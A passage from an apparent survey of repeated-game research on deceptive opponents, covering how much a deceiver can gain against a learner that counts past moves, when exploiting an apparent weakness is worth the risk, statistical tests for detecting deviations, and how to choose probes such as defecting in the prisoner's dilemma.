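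(most the deceiver can earn by choosing its sequence of actions) − *T* × (Stackelberg value per round)

In matching pennies the Stackelberg value is zero, so the bonus against the learner above is 100 over 100 rounds. In any two-player zero-sum game the Stackelberg value equals the deceiver's game value, so the bonus is also what the learner loses relative to safe play.

Letting the learner sit out does not solve the problem. In one of Ahmadi and colleagues' games, the learner has a third option that gives it a tiny payoff whatever the opponent does. It sits out this way when the counts are level, except in the first round, when it has no record and plays heads. The deceiver alternates tails and heads as before. It wins the first two rounds, and then the learner sits out every odd round and loses every even one. After 100 rounds the deceiver has won 51, although its Stackelberg value is still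 zero. This bonus grows in proportion to the number of rounds, even though no single payoff is larger than 1.

The loss can be much larger if payoffs have no limit. In a variant, the deceiver has a third action that wins a jackpot if the learner is sitting out. The deceiver brings the counts level, waits for the learner to sit out for its tiny safe payment, and collects the jackpot. The learner did not expect this because the deceiver had never used that action. For the learner, *G* was a fraction of a penny and *L* was enormous, so even a very small *q* should have kept it from sitting out, but a learner that only counts past actions never estimates *q*.

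Some games have no deception bonus. In Ahmadi and colleagues' example, the deceiver could earn 10 in a round if the learner chose a certain action. But that action always gives the learner 0 and its other action always gives it 1, so no history of play will tempt it to switch. The deceiver can earn only 1 a round, which it could also get by announcing its strategy. An agent whose best action is the same whatever its opponent does doesn't need an opponent model, and a false one cannot hurt it.

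A deceiver also has to find a profitable sequence of actions, which can be extremely hard. Ahmadi and colleagues proved this by turning 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for each variable satisfies a list of conditions, into a zero-sum game. In the game, the learner makes one mistake that causes a very large loss, but only if the deceiver's earlier actions encode a solution to the 3-SAT problem. Finding a good deception is therefore at least as hard as solving 3-SAT. Unless P = NP, this rules out efficient methods that always get within a fixed percentage of the best payoff, or within an error that grows like *T* to some fixed power below 1.

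The result offers little protection in small games, because Ahmadi and colleagues also give an exact method that records the best total payoff for every combination of action counts. With two actions and 100 rounds, there are only about 5,000 combinations to check. The deceiver also does not need to know the learner's exact rule. Another of their methods earns about half the best possible payoff in a long game if the deceiver has a list of possible rules, the learner remembers only a limited number of rounds, and some "blank" action can clear that memory.

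Some deceptions take a lot of patience. Ahmadi and colleagues construct a game in which the deceiver has only five actions and the learner makes no mistake that the deceiver can profit from until round 12,901. The deceiver neither gains nor loses before then, so an agent would be wrong to take 12,900 harmless rounds as proof of good faith.

These games are extreme by design, so Ahmadi and colleagues generated random games to see what deception might typically be worth. Payoffs were between −1 and 1, and each combination of settings was run for 500 trials. The learner played the action that would have done best against the deceiver's past actions. The researchers first varied the number of actions in 25-round games, then the number of rounds in three-action games.

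On average, the bonus was substantially larger in zero-sum games than in general-sum games, where both players can gain from the same outcome. In zero-sum games it also rose with the number of actions, perhaps because a deceiver with more actions is more likely to have a strong reply to whatever the learner does. In general-sum games it stayed low and changed little with the number of actions. In both kinds of game it grew roughly in proportion to the number of rounds, so deception was about as profitable per round in longer games as in shorter ones.

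*L* is therefore likely to be larger when an agent's interests are directly opposed to its opponent's. But the experiments measure what a deceiver could win if it knew the learner's rule exactly and the learner never randomised. A real deceiver usually knows less, and some learning rules allow no deception bonus.

### What real errors are worth

An agent that refuses to exploit anybody, because there are so many ways to lose, could give up many wins. *Winning Without Observing Payoffs* (Blum and Dutz, 2024) considers repeated games like rock-paper-scissors, in which each action beats at least one other and loses to at least one other. The agent sees only its opponent's actions. It does not know which action beats which, and never finds out whether it has won a round. Blum and Dutz show that it can still win nearly every round if it knows what kind of bias the opponent has.

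One of their opponents commits the gambler's fallacy. It assumes that the agent's least-used action is "overdue", and plays something that beats it. In rock-paper-scissors, the agent can exploit this as follows:

1. In rounds 1 to 3, it plays rock, paper and scissors once each. By round 3 scissors is overdue, so the opponent plays rock, which tells the agent that rock beats scissors.
2. In rounds 4 to 6, it plays each action again, leaving rock until last. The opponent replies to the overdue rock with paper, so the agent learns that paper beats rock.
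3. In rounds 7 and 8, it plays rock and paper, which leaves scissors overdue again.
4. From round 9 on, it plays paper every time. Scissors stays overdue, so the opponent keeps playing rock and keeps losing.

Blum and Dutz prove similar guarantees for other biases. The table lists them for a game with *n* actions, along with their values for 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors. The figures in the last column are for an agent that loses every round it is not guaranteed to win.

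| Opponent's habit | Rounds the agent might not win | Guaranteed wins in 100 rounds | Minimum net profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plays what would have beaten the agent's last action | *n* + 1 | 96 | 92 |
| Gambler's fallacy | 3*n* − 1 | 92 | 84 |
| Repeats an action after a win, and moves to the next after a loss or tie | 2*n*² − 2*n* + 1 | 87 | 74 |

Safe play would break even on average in all three cases, so an agent that played safe out of mistaken suspicion would give up a gain of at least 74 over 100 rounds. It would lose less against most people. Blum and Dutz mention evidence that people playing rock-paper-scissors follow the third habit only approximately, but their proofs require an opponent that always follows its habit. They leave biases that involve chance to future work.

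They also show that the agent can beat an opponent that plays whatever would have done best against the agent's past actions, though the number of rounds needed to learn how may grow exponentially with the number of actions. The learner in the deception experiments follows the same rule as this opponent. An agent that uses the rule to exploit other players' errors is therefore predictable itself.

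These results depend heavily on the agent knowing the bias. Blum and Dutz describe one opponent that always plays what would have beaten the agent's last action, and another that always plays what would have lost to it. If the agent does not know the rules, the first opponent in rock-paper-scissors looks exactly like the second in a reversed version of the game, where scissors beats rock and so on. Any move that wins in one case loses in the other, so the agent cannot guarantee a profit, even though it could beat either opponent if it knew which one it faced. A deceiver that imitates a bias creates a similar problem, since it can follow the habit while the agent is learning it and then stop.

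### What makes the costs unequal

In a single round of matching pennies, *G* and *L* are the same. Over a series of games they can be very different, and *rising stakes* are one reason. Suppose the agent in the earlier example, where the opponent may be playing 50 heads as bait, decides at the start to play heads in all 100 rounds. A real fool keeps playing heads to the end, while a hustler switches to tails halfway.

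| Stakes after round 50 | Gain from a real fool (*G*) | Loss to a hustler (*L*) | Worth exploiting if *q* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 100 | 0 | 100% |
| Doubled | 150 | 50 | 75% |
| Tripled | 200 | 100 | 67% |
| Ten times higher | 550 | 450 | 55% |

At constant stakes the agent loses nothing to this hustle compared with safe play, so it may as well play along. Each increase in the later stakes makes *L* larger relative to *G*. But the agent does not have to decide everything at the start. After round 50 it has won 50, which it keeps whatever it does next. From then on *G* and *L* are equal and the threshold is 50% for any increase in stakes, so an agent that thinks it can take the risk because it is ahead is using the wrong threshold.

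The agent should also revise *q* when the stakes rise, because a hustler would choose that moment to switch. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024), who study how to manage an intelligence source over time, note that in models of reputation a player typically builds trust first and exploits it later. In *The rational timing of surprise*, Robert Axelrod (1979) applied similar reasoning to governments that hold a means of deception in reserve, such as a double agent. He concluded that leaders may be most overconfident about predicting their opponents when the stakes become large, and warned that better observation technology may increase the potential for surprise and deception.

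*Irreversible harm* raises *L* because the agent loses its future opportunities as well as the stake. For example, a pool player with only $10 left might expect to make $80 from later games. Winning the next game brings in $10, but losing it costs $90 in total, so the break-even probability falls from 50% to 10%. Even 10% may be too high, since Coleman's rule assumes a player who is indifferent to risk.

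Mistaken suspicion can do permanent damage too. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, an agent that retaliates against an accidental defection may lose all the cooperation that would have followed, so *G* can be larger than *L*.

A *short horizon* matters because it leaves an agent less time to recover from a mistake. Suppose the agent in matching pennies plays heads against an apparent heads player, but switches permanently to a fair coin after losing ten rounds. With 100 rounds left, it can win 100 from a real fool and lose at most 10 to a deceiver, so exploiting is worthwhile unless *q* is above 91%. With 20 rounds left the threshold is 67%, and with ten or fewer it is back to 50%, because the agent has no time to benefit from stopping. This rule is a crude form of loss budget, and it works only if the agent can't lose too much in a single round.

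A short game also leaves the agent less time to use what it learns. In a game with 20 actions, Blum and Dutz's guarantee against the opponent that changes its action after a loss or tie allows for up to 761 rounds without a win. If the game lasts only 500 rounds, the agent has no guaranteed gain to weigh against the chance that the opponent is faking the habit.

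## Testing the record of play for signs of deception

Applying the break-even rule requires an estimate of *q*, the probability that the opponent is deceptive. Past play can help estimate *q* only if a deceiver behaves differently from the player it imitates.

### Why no test can detect perfect imitation

Bayes' rule describes the effect of evidence in terms of odds:

odds of deception afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

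The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the observed moves if the opponent is deceptive, divided by their probability if it is merely irrational. If a hustler copies a beginner perfectly, any record of play is equally likely to come from either, so the ratio is 1. An agent that initially assigns a 10% probability to deception will still assign it 10% after a thousand games. No statistical method can distinguish the two players from the record alone.

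The agent can still use information from outside the record, such as how common hustlers are in that pool hall and what incentives the opponent has. Someone leaving town before the stakes could rise, for example, has little reason to lose on purpose. Without such information, the agent has to rely on the imitation being imperfect.

### An imitation that slips at high stakes

Suppose a fool makes an error in 20% of rounds at any stake. A deceiver makes errors in 20% of cheap rounds, but in only 2% of expensive ones, where losing on purpose costs too much. Cheap rounds tell the agent nothing. Expensive rounds do:

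| Result of an expensive round | Probability for a deceiver | Probability for a fool | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 98% | 80% | 1.225 |
| Error | 2% | 20% | 0.1 |

The ratios from separate rounds multiply, so thirty high-stakes rounds without an error favour deception by 1.225 to the power 30, or about 440 to 1. That would raise a 10% probability of deception to 98%. A single error cancels the evidence from about eleven error-free rounds.

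However, the deceiver may strike in the first expensive round, before which the ratio is still 1. One clean round raises a 10% suspicion only to 12%, and by then the agent has already lost the money. If the agent staked everything it had, the other 29 rounds never take place. This evidence is useful only when there are many expensive rounds and the agent can afford to lose several.

The 440 to 1 ratio also compares only two explanations. A beginner who concentrates harder when more money is at stake would also make fewer errors in those rounds, and the same record could support that explanation just as strongly. *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?* (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2019) makes the general point that an agent's updated beliefs rank the types of opponent on its list against one another but do not show that any of them is correct.

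### Testing one explanation at a time

An agent can instead test a single explanation without listing the alternatives. In an ordinary significance test, it calculates the *p-value*, which is how often a result at least as extreme as the observed one would occur if the explanation were true. If the agent rejects the explanation whenever the p-value is 5% or less, it will reject a true explanation at most about 5% of the time.

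*Nonparametric Strategy Test* (Ganzfried, 2023) presents a test of whether an opponent is following a given mixed strategy. It has two parts, because a player can have the right frequencies and still be predictable. For example, a player who keeps repeating rock, paper, scissors uses each action a third of the time but loses every round to anyone who notices the pattern. A chi-squared test compares the frequencies with the target, and a runs test checks the order. A run is an unbroken stretch of the same action, so the sequence RRPPPSPRR has five runs. Shuffling those nine moves at random would give 6.3 runs on average, so five is unremarkable in such a short sequence. The agent rejects the hypothesis that the opponent is following the strategy if either part has a p-value of 2.5% or less, which keeps the combined false-positive rate to about 5%.

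Ganzfried applied the test to 500 people who had each played 50 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a computer. The test rejected random play for 195 of them, and for 168 of those only the runs test was significant. Most of the detectable departures from random play were therefore in the order of the moves, which a model that only counts actions would miss.

Fifty rounds are too few to detect a modest bias, so Ganzfried goes too far in concluding that the other 305 people, or 61%, were following the random strategy. A player who chose rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each would fail the frequency test less than one time in ten, even though an opponent who always played paper would win an average of 0.1 per round against them.

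Ganzfried proposes that the agent play its equilibrium strategy for a fixed number of rounds, then use the test to check whether the opponent was playing equilibrium too. The agent starts exploiting the opponent only if the test rejects this. This should reduce the risk from strong opponents who play well from the start. But a hustler who feigns weakness will fail the test just as a real beginner would, and the agent will go on to exploit the apparent weakness as the hustler intended.

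### Tests that stay valid after every round

An agent facing a possible hustler wants to check for a change after every round, but ordinary significance tests are unreliable when used this way. Their 5% error rate applies to one check at a sample size chosen in advance, and each further check is another chance for random variation to look significant. With ten evenly spaced checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is roughly 19%, and with unlimited checks a false alarm is practically certain. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems*, compare this to p-hacking, the practice of reanalysing data until something looks significant.

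Their solution treats the test as a series of bets. The agent starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets against the explanation it is testing, on terms that would not be profitable on average if the explanation were true. Large winnings are therefore evidence that the explanation is false. By Ville's inequality, if the explanation is true, the chance that the agent's total ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20. If the agent rejects the explanation only when its total reaches 20, it can check after every round, for any number of rounds, and keep its overall false-alarm rate at or below 5%.

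The likelihood ratio in the earlier example is a bet of this kind. The agent multiplies its money by 1.225 after an expensive round without an error and by 0.1 after an error. Against a real fool, the average multiplier is 0.8 × 1.225 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 1. If the agent raises the alarm when its money reaches 20 times the starting amount, it will do so after fifteen error-free expensive rounds from the start, and it will wrongly accuse a real fool at most 5% of the time.

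Gauthier and colleagues develop two versions. The first tests whether players are in equilibrium, using the payoffs each could have earned with other actions. In matching pennies, suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, the agent tosses a fair coin, and the opponent plays heads 60% of the time. The agent could have averaged 0.6 instead of 0.5 by always playing heads, so a bet that heads would have been the better choice tends to make money. With a 5% false-alarm rate, their theorem guarantees detection within about 10,000 rounds on average. The true average may be much lower, but halving the bias more than quadruples this upper bound.

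However, a fool and a hustler pretending to be one both deviate from equilibrium, so this version finds opponents that look exploitable but doesn't show which are safe to exploit. The second version is more useful for detecting deception. It tests whether a player is following a specified strategy, such as the agent's model of a fool, by comparing each move's probability under that strategy with its probability under a suspected alternative.

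In one experiment, a predator on a ten-by-ten grid mostly moved at random but sometimes chased its prey. Because the chase rate was unknown, the monitor averaged the likelihood ratios for several possible rates. Detection time grew with the inverse square of the chase rate, so a predator that chased half as often took about four times as long to detect. Small deviations also take many observations to confirm in practice. A related test, used in a poker program in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026), needed around 1,000 observations to confirm that an opponent was taking an action 28% of the time instead of 10%.

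The guarantees on detection time assume that the deviating player uses one fixed strategy. A hustler who plays like a beginner for an hour and then like an expert violates that assumption. The limit on false alarms still holds, but the agent is not guaranteed to notice the change quickly.

### Punishing a detected deviation

A test can also deter deviations if the opponent knows what will follow an alarm. Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues (2026), in *Test-then-Punish*, study players who agree on a mixed strategy for each of them but see only one another's moves. They keep to the agreement until a test gives evidence that somebody has broken it, then switch permanently to a less rewarding equilibrium. Capitaine and colleagues compare this to anti-doping programmes, which test whether an athlete's blood values over time are consistent with natural variation.

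Their first test is also a bet that players can check after every round. For each move, it divides the player's frequency of that action so far, slightly adjusted towards equal use of all actions, by the agreed probability. It then multiplies the results together. Suppose two players agree to toss fair coins and accept a 5% chance of ever punishing by mistake, which sets the threshold at 40. If one player shows heads every time, the product passes 40 on the ninth toss.

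But if the same player first tosses fairly for a hundred rounds and gets fifty heads, it can then show heads forty times in a row without crossing the threshold. As with fictitious play, an agent that counts the whole record is slow to notice a change. Capitaine and colleagues note that a player with a good record can deviate for longer before the test detects it. Their guarantee of detection therefore covers only players who deviate in the same way from the start.

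Their second test divides the game into batches of equal length and compares each batch's frequencies with the agreement, without counting earlier batches. This covers every kind of deviation, including a long period of good behaviour followed by a betrayal, because a player who passes the test in a batch cannot have gained much in it. However, Capitaine and colleagues prove that random variation will eventually lead honest players to punish each other by mistake if the agreed strategies involve chance and the test is reasonably strict. With a 1% chance of a false alarm in each batch, this would take 100 batches on average. The mistaken punishment can come late enough that patient players lose little.

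The batches in the proof are also very long. For two players with two actions each, payoffs between 0 and 1, and a tolerance of 0.1, the formula gives about 1.1 million rounds per batch. Shorter batches might work in practice, but the proof doesn't guarantee it. Both tests assume that the same game repeats with the same payoffs, so neither covers a hustler who waits for one very large bet.

### Noticing an opponent that thinks further ahead

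So far the agent has needed a description of either the deceiver or an agreed strategy. *Detecting and Deterring Manipulation in a Cognitive Hierarchy* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) considers an agent that cannot describe its deceiver because the deceiver reasons more deeply than it does. In the paper's model, the simplest players do not think about what others believe. Players one level up work out what the simplest players want, players two levels up model the beliefs of players one level up, and so on. Each player can model only the levels below its own, so a higher-level opponent can predict the agent while following a plan the agent cannot imagine.

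Their method is called ℵ-IPOMDP. An IPOMDP, or interactive partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard way to plan while holding beliefs about other agents. The ℵ (aleph) stands for an added alarm and a fallback policy. It works as follows:

1. The agent lists the types of opponent it can model and updates its beliefs about them by Bayes' rule.
2. For each type, it checks whether the opponent's moves look typical. It can compare the frequency of each action with what the type would produce. If the type's behaviour changes with the history, the agent simulates many sequences of its moves and compresses them with gzip, a common file-compression program. An observed sequence that compresses unusually well or badly fails the check.
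3. It also simulates its own total reward against each type and checks whether its actual total falls within the expected range.
4. It permanently rules out any type that fails either check.
5. If no types are left, it concludes that it faces an opponent it cannot model and switches to the fallback policy.

The fallback policy depends on the game. In a zero-sum game, the agent chooses the action with the best worst-case result. In games where both players can gain, Alon and colleagues use a *grim trigger*, in which the agent refuses to cooperate for the rest of the game. This hurts the agent too, but an opponent that can predict this response may avoid provoking it.

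#### The ultimatum game

Alon and colleagues first tested the method in twelve rounds of the ultimatum game. In each round, a sender offers a receiver a share of one unit of money, in steps of a tenth. If the receiver refuses, both get nothing. The receiver knows of two kinds of sender. One makes random offers, and the other starts low and raises its offers after a refusal. The receiver benefits from refusing the second kind early on, but refusing a random sender gains it nothing, so it accepts whatever a random sender offers.

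A deceptive sender opens with a fairly high offer. The bargaining senders would almost never do this, so the receiver concludes that the sender is random. The sender then cuts its offers sharply, and the receiver keeps accepting. Bayes' rule does not correct the mistake, because a random sender is equally likely to make any sequence of offers, including a long run of low ones. Depending on its type, the deceiver kept 40% to 70% more than the receiver expected.

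The two added checks can flag a run of low offers that the likelihood misses. A random sender is as likely to produce that run as any other sequence, but the run is repetitive and pays the receiver far less than random offers usually would. Deceptive senders facing the ℵ-IPOMDP receiver still pretended to be random, but they had to vary their offers and make enough generous ones to avoid the alarm. In one setting, the ratio of the sender's total earnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40%.

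#### The zero-sum game

In the zero-sum test, chance picks one of two payoff tables at the start. Each entry is what the column player pays the row player, and a negative number means payment the other way:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table 1, top row | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Table 1, bottom row | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Table 2, top row | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Table 2, bottom row | 0 | 4 | 2 |

The row player may know which table applies, but the column player does not, and nobody sees the payoffs until twelve rounds are over. A simple row player chooses top in table 1 and bottom in table 2, which reveals the table. A more sophisticated row player in table 1 opens with bottom, so that a trusting column player infers table 2, chooses left and loses 4. A column player one level higher anticipates this bluff and chooses right, winning 2 from the row player whenever the row player chooses bottom.

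The row player is now exploited by an opponent it cannot model. Without the alarm, it attributes the column player's odd choices to random error and keeps losing. With the alarm, it notices that the choices are not typical of any column player it knows and switches to top, which can never lose money in table 1. The column player responds by choosing middle, and both end up with zero. Because the payoffs are hidden, the row player cannot use the reward check and has to rely entirely on the pattern of moves.

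### False alarms and deceivers who know the test

An alarm means that the agent's models do not fit the opponent's behaviour, but this does not establish deception. Like Masters and Sardina's rationality measure, the alarm detects strange behaviour without explaining it. Alon and colleagues acknowledge that an innocent mistake by the opponent or a wrong assumption by the agent might set it off. They suggest that an oversensitive version could be a model of paranoia.

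In the ultimatum game, strict alarm settings led the receiver to treat truly random senders as deceivers. It then refused all their offers and earned nothing more. Against one deceptive sender, some settings also cut the receiver's earnings by more than half compared with having no alarm. No setting was best against every type of sender. Alon and colleagues propose replacing the yes-or-no alarm with a degree of confidence, which would allow a milder response to weak evidence.

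False alarms are a particular problem when deceivers are rare. If 10 out of 1,000 opponents are deceivers, a test that catches all of them and wrongly flags 5% of the others will raise about 60 alarms, and about 50 of them will be false. An agent that treats each alarm as proof will usually be wrong. It should use the alarm to update its prior estimate of *q* and compare the result with the break-even probability.

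Deceivers who know the test can adjust to it. In the example with expensive rounds, a deceiver could play eleven of them well and make a deliberate error in the twelfth. The likelihood ratio would climb to 9.3, fall back to 0.93, and never reach the alarm threshold of 20, however often the deceiver repeated the pattern. A test designed for an opponent that errs in one expensive round out of twelve would catch this deceiver after 45 expensive rounds. But the deceiver could then err slightly more often, and could do so again each time the test was redesigned, until its error rate matched the fool's 20%.

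Each adjustment made to pass a test costs the deceiver money, so a test the deceiver knows about can be worthwhile even if it never raises an alarm. Alon and colleagues assume that the deceiver knows exactly how their method works. Their deceptive senders continued to deceive but gained less from it, and one type usually stopped playing because the offers it would have had to make were not worth making. The test works only when the deceiver needs many rounds to profit, because one who needs a single round can imitate the fool perfectly until that round.

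Tests of past play also miss anything the opponent would do only in situations that have not yet come up. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy call their method passive because it does not try out different parts of the model it is testing, and they found that this can be a drawback. Alon and colleagues note that security systems need to probe users actively to confirm users' identities, which their own method does not do.

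## Choosing a probe

Suppose an agent and its opponent have both cooperated in every round so far of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The opponent may cooperate whatever the agent does, or it may follow a grim trigger and never cooperate again after a single defection. Both explanations fit the record, so the agent can tell them apart only by defecting. *Online Multiagent Learning against Memory Bounded Adversaries* (Chakraborty and Stone, 2008) uses this pair of opponents to show that no learner can play optimally against both unless it can restart the game.

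### An irreversible probe

Whether a defection is worth the risk depends on the payoffs. Suppose each player scores 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector scores 5 and the other player scores 0. The agent uses a *discount factor* of 0.9, so a point in the next round is worth 0.9 of a point now, a point in the round after that is worth 0.81, and so on. Scoring 1 in every round forever is worth 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10.

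If the agent keeps cooperating, it earns 3 × 10 = 30 against either opponent. If it defects against the grim-trigger player, it earns 5 once and at best 1 a round afterwards, a total of 5 + 0.9 × 10 = 14. Against the unconditional cooperator it can defect forever and earn 5 × 10 = 50. Defecting therefore either gains 20 or loses 16. If *p* now stands for the chance that the opponent is an unconditional cooperator, defecting pays when

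20*p* > 16(1 − *p*), or *p* > 16/36, about 44%

Seeing the opponent's reply doesn't help the agent here, because once the agent has defected, its best choice is to keep defecting whichever opponent it has met.

Some learning methods would make this bet without considering the odds. In any situation it has not yet seen, Chakraborty and Stone's learner assumes that the opponent will make whatever reply suits the learner best. This assumption gets it to explore, but also makes a first defection look attractive however likely a grim trigger is. Their guarantee of optimal play covers only games in which the learner can always return to earlier situations. *Universal Learning of Repeated Matrix Games* (Poland and Hutter, 2005) describes an even harsher environment. Either of two actions is harmless if the agent sticks to it from the start, but the first change of action brings the maximum loss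 in every later round. Any sensible learner will try both actions and therefore incur this loss.

Reversibility is a matter of degree. One of the opponents in Chakraborty and Stone's tests, which they call "Godfather-strict", cooperates only if the other player has cooperated throughout the last *k* rounds. It punishes a single defection for *k* rounds and then forgives it. An agent that suspects it faces either this player or an unconditional cooperator can defect once, return to cooperation while it waits for the reply, and resume defecting only if no punishment comes. Against the unconditional cooperator this cautious plan earns 48.2. Against the punisher the agent scores 5, then 0 for *k* rounds, then 3 a round:

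| Length of punishment | Agent's total after the probe | Cost compared with 30 | Probe pays if the chance of an unconditional cooperator exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 29.3 | 0.7 | 4% |
| 3 rounds | 24.7 | 5.3 | 23% |
| 5 rounds | 20.9 | 9.1 | 33% |
| Permanent (agent keeps defecting) | 14.0 | 16.0 | 44% |

Here the reply matters. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the opponent is an unconditional cooperator and an 80% chance that it punishes for one round. The cautious plan earns 33.1 on average, while permanent defection earns 21.2. Without looking at the reply, the agent can earn at most 30, by cooperating permanently, so the information is worth 3.1.

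### Looking ahead through the opponent's replies

These calculations are small cases of the lookahead method that Carmel and Markovitch used with their probability distribution over a list of opponent models. In outline, an agent that uses it works as follows:

1. It takes one of its available actions and works out how each model on the list would respond.
2. For each possible response, it updates the probabilities of the models by Bayes' rule.
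3. It repeats the exercise from the new situation, with the new probabilities, for as many rounds ahead as it can afford.
4. It averages the resulting totals, weighting each by its probability, and takes the action with the highest average.

Chalkiadakis and Boutilier (2003), in *Coordination in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, write the same idea as an equation. Let *b* be the agent's *belief state*, which holds its probabilities for the opponent's strategies, the current situation and whatever history those strategies depend on. In a repeated game with known payoffs, the value of action *a* is

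*Q*(*a*, *b*) = sum over replies *x* of Pr(*x* | *b*) × [*r*(*a*, *x*) + *γV*(*b*′)]

Here *r* is the immediate payoff, *γ* is the discount factor, *b*′ is the belief state after the agent sees *x*, and *V*(*b*′) is the value of the best action from there. *V*(*b*′) includes the value of information because a sharper belief leads to better choices later. It also reflects lasting damage, since *b*′ includes the history and a model of a grim-trigger player will predict defection in every later round. The agent therefore needs no separate rule for when to explore.

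Taking a random action now and then is a common alternative, but it doesn't account for the damage the action may do. Albrecht and Stone credit this warning to *Exploration Strategies for Model-based Learning in Multi-agent Systems* (Carmel and Markovitch, 1999). In that paper's experiments with the iterated prisoner's dilemma, an agent that used lookahead did better than agents that explored in other ways.

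Those results provide little evidence about deceivers. Albrecht and Stone classify Carmel and Markovitch's 1999 method as assuming that the opponent's behaviour is fixed and deterministic. Later experiments used similarly simple opponents. *A General Framework for Interacting Bayes-Optimally with Self-Interested Agents* (2013) compared a newer Bayesian planner with Chalkiadakis and Boutilier's method in a prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs above. The 100 opponents were randomly generated and reacted only to the previous round, so none had a long-term plan to hide.

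Keeping several models of the opponent protects the agent from mistaken suspicion. In *Opponent Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2019), an agent failed to exploit its opponent when it assumed the opponent was a more sophisticated learner than it really was. An agent that considered both possibilities and updated their probabilities by Bayes' rule put most of its probability on the correct one.

### Why the agent cannot look far enough

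Two players with two actions each can produce four outcomes a round, so there are 65,536 possible sequences over eight rounds and about a trillion over twenty. The computation needed for exact lookahead therefore grows exponentially with the number of rounds, and more actions, more players or hidden information make the problem worse.

Searching only a few rounds ahead discourages probes whose benefits arrive slowly. Suppose two players are stuck defecting, and the agent sees a 5% chance that the opponent copies the agent's last move and a 95% chance that it always defects. Cooperating once lowers the agent's immediate payoff by 1 but could lead to lasting cooperation. Even without discounting, the experiment needs 11 rounds to break even on average, so a program that looks eight rounds ahead will never try it. If the chance that the opponent copies is only 1%, the experiment needs 51 rounds.

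Poland and Hutter had a similar problem with a Bayesian agent that looked eight rounds ahead. To make it explore, they had it assume that any payoff it had not yet seen might be very large. They also found that an agent that always looks a fixed distance ahead can start a plan and abandon it a round later, because the end point has moved. One version therefore looked eight rounds ahead, then seven, and so on down to two before starting again.

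Chalkiadakis and Boutilier tried two shortcuts. In the first, the agent considers every possible result of its next action, but then treats its beliefs as fixed. In the second, the agent assumes that an action will reveal its own true value, and counts the information only if it would change the agent's choice. Suppose the best action seems to be worth 30 and the second-best 28. Learning that the second-best is worth 26 gains nothing, since the agent would not have chosen it. Learning that it is worth 35 gains 5, and learning that the best is worth only 20 gains 8. The agent averages these gains over a sample of possible models and adds the result to the action's expected value.

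*Strategically Efficient Exploration in Competitive Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Loftin, Saha and colleagues) shows that optimistic exploration can waste a learner's time in zero-sum games. This finding is useful when choosing a probe, because it is easy to mistake curiosity about an opponent for a need to know.

Chalkiadakis and Boutilier tested their shortcuts in a game where both players receive the same payoff. The players can coordinate in two ways worth 10 each or settle for a safe outcome worth 2, but they are penalised if they aim for different 10s. With a penalty of 20 and a discount factor of 0.95, several rival methods, designed to reach a 10, did so in virtually all of their 30 runs. But they lost so much on the way that both Bayesian agents earned significantly more, despite reaching a 10 in only 25 and 14 runs. With a penalty of 100 and good prior information about the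 payoffs, the Bayesian agents usually settled for the safe outcome and did much better than the others, so it was often best not to find out what the partner would do.

However, when the agents cared less about the future, with a discount factor of 0.75, a general-purpose learning method beat one of the two Bayesian agents. The players also had identical interests, so neither could gain by misleading the other. Chalkiadakis and Boutilier warn that an inaccurate prior can easily mislead their agent, and a deceiver would try to supply one.

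With larger groups, the agent may not need even these shortcuts. In *Single-Agent Planning in a Multi-Agent System*, Zhu and Lin (2025) used a route-planning problem with up to 50 agents to compare planners that reason about types of opponent. A simple class of planners called "safe-agents" did well enough in most cases.

### What makes a deceiver give itself away

The opponents so far follow fixed rules. A deceiver chooses its answer to a probe with an eye to what the agent will conclude. Let *c* be the amount a deceiver gives up by answering as a fool would, compared with its most profitable immediate reply. Let *V* be the present value of what it expects to win later if it keeps its disguise, beyond what it could win once exposed. It will drop the act only if

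*c* > *V*

If *c* is less than *V*, the deceiver gives the same answer as the fool, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the agent learns nothing. If the fool's answer is also the most profitable one, *c* is zero and repeating the probe won't help. When *c* is close to *V*, a deceiver may randomize its replies, as the ordinary chain store does in its last few towns.

Take the stranger in the pool hall, and suppose that beginners always lose to him and hustlers beat him whenever they want to. The hustler is hoping for one $100 game, and the stranger will walk away if he loses before then. Throwing a game at stake *s* costs the hustler 2*s*, because he loses *s* when he could have won it. He will therefore throw any game for less than $50 and win any game for more. The stranger has these options:

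| Stranger's plan | Result against a beginner | Result against a hustler | Worth doing if the chance of a hustler is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play for $100 at once | +$100 | −$100 | 50% |
| Play for $10 first, then $100 | +$110 | −$90 | 55% |
| Play for $51 first, then $100 | +$151 | −$51 | 75% |

The stranger learns nothing about who he is playing by winning the $10 game, which improves his prospects only because he keeps the $10. The $51 game would distinguish the two possible opponents, and it makes the plan worthwhile even when he is much more suspicious, but only because a hustler would take the $51 and reveal himself. This loss is unavoidable in a zero-sum game, because whatever the deceiver gains by dropping the act comes from the agent. The agent can therefore use such a probe only if it can afford to lose the stake.

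A deceiver may repeatedly give up reward to maintain its disguise. In one game that Ahmadi and colleagues construct, a player facing a learning opponent can earn 1 every round by always taking its best immediate payoff. It does better by giving up the 1 every other round, which tempts the learner into a choice that gives the deceiver a jackpot in the next round. With a jackpot of 10, the deceiver averages 5 a round. A tester who expected a capable player to take the 1 would wrongly conclude, each time the deceiver gave it up, that it did not know how to take it.

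The agent usually has to guess *V*. Against an agent that learns by counting past actions, the deception bonus gives a rough idea of how large *V* could be. The guess matters a great deal because a hustler hoping for a $1,000 game will throw any game under $500, so a win against him at $51 is no longer evidence of anything.

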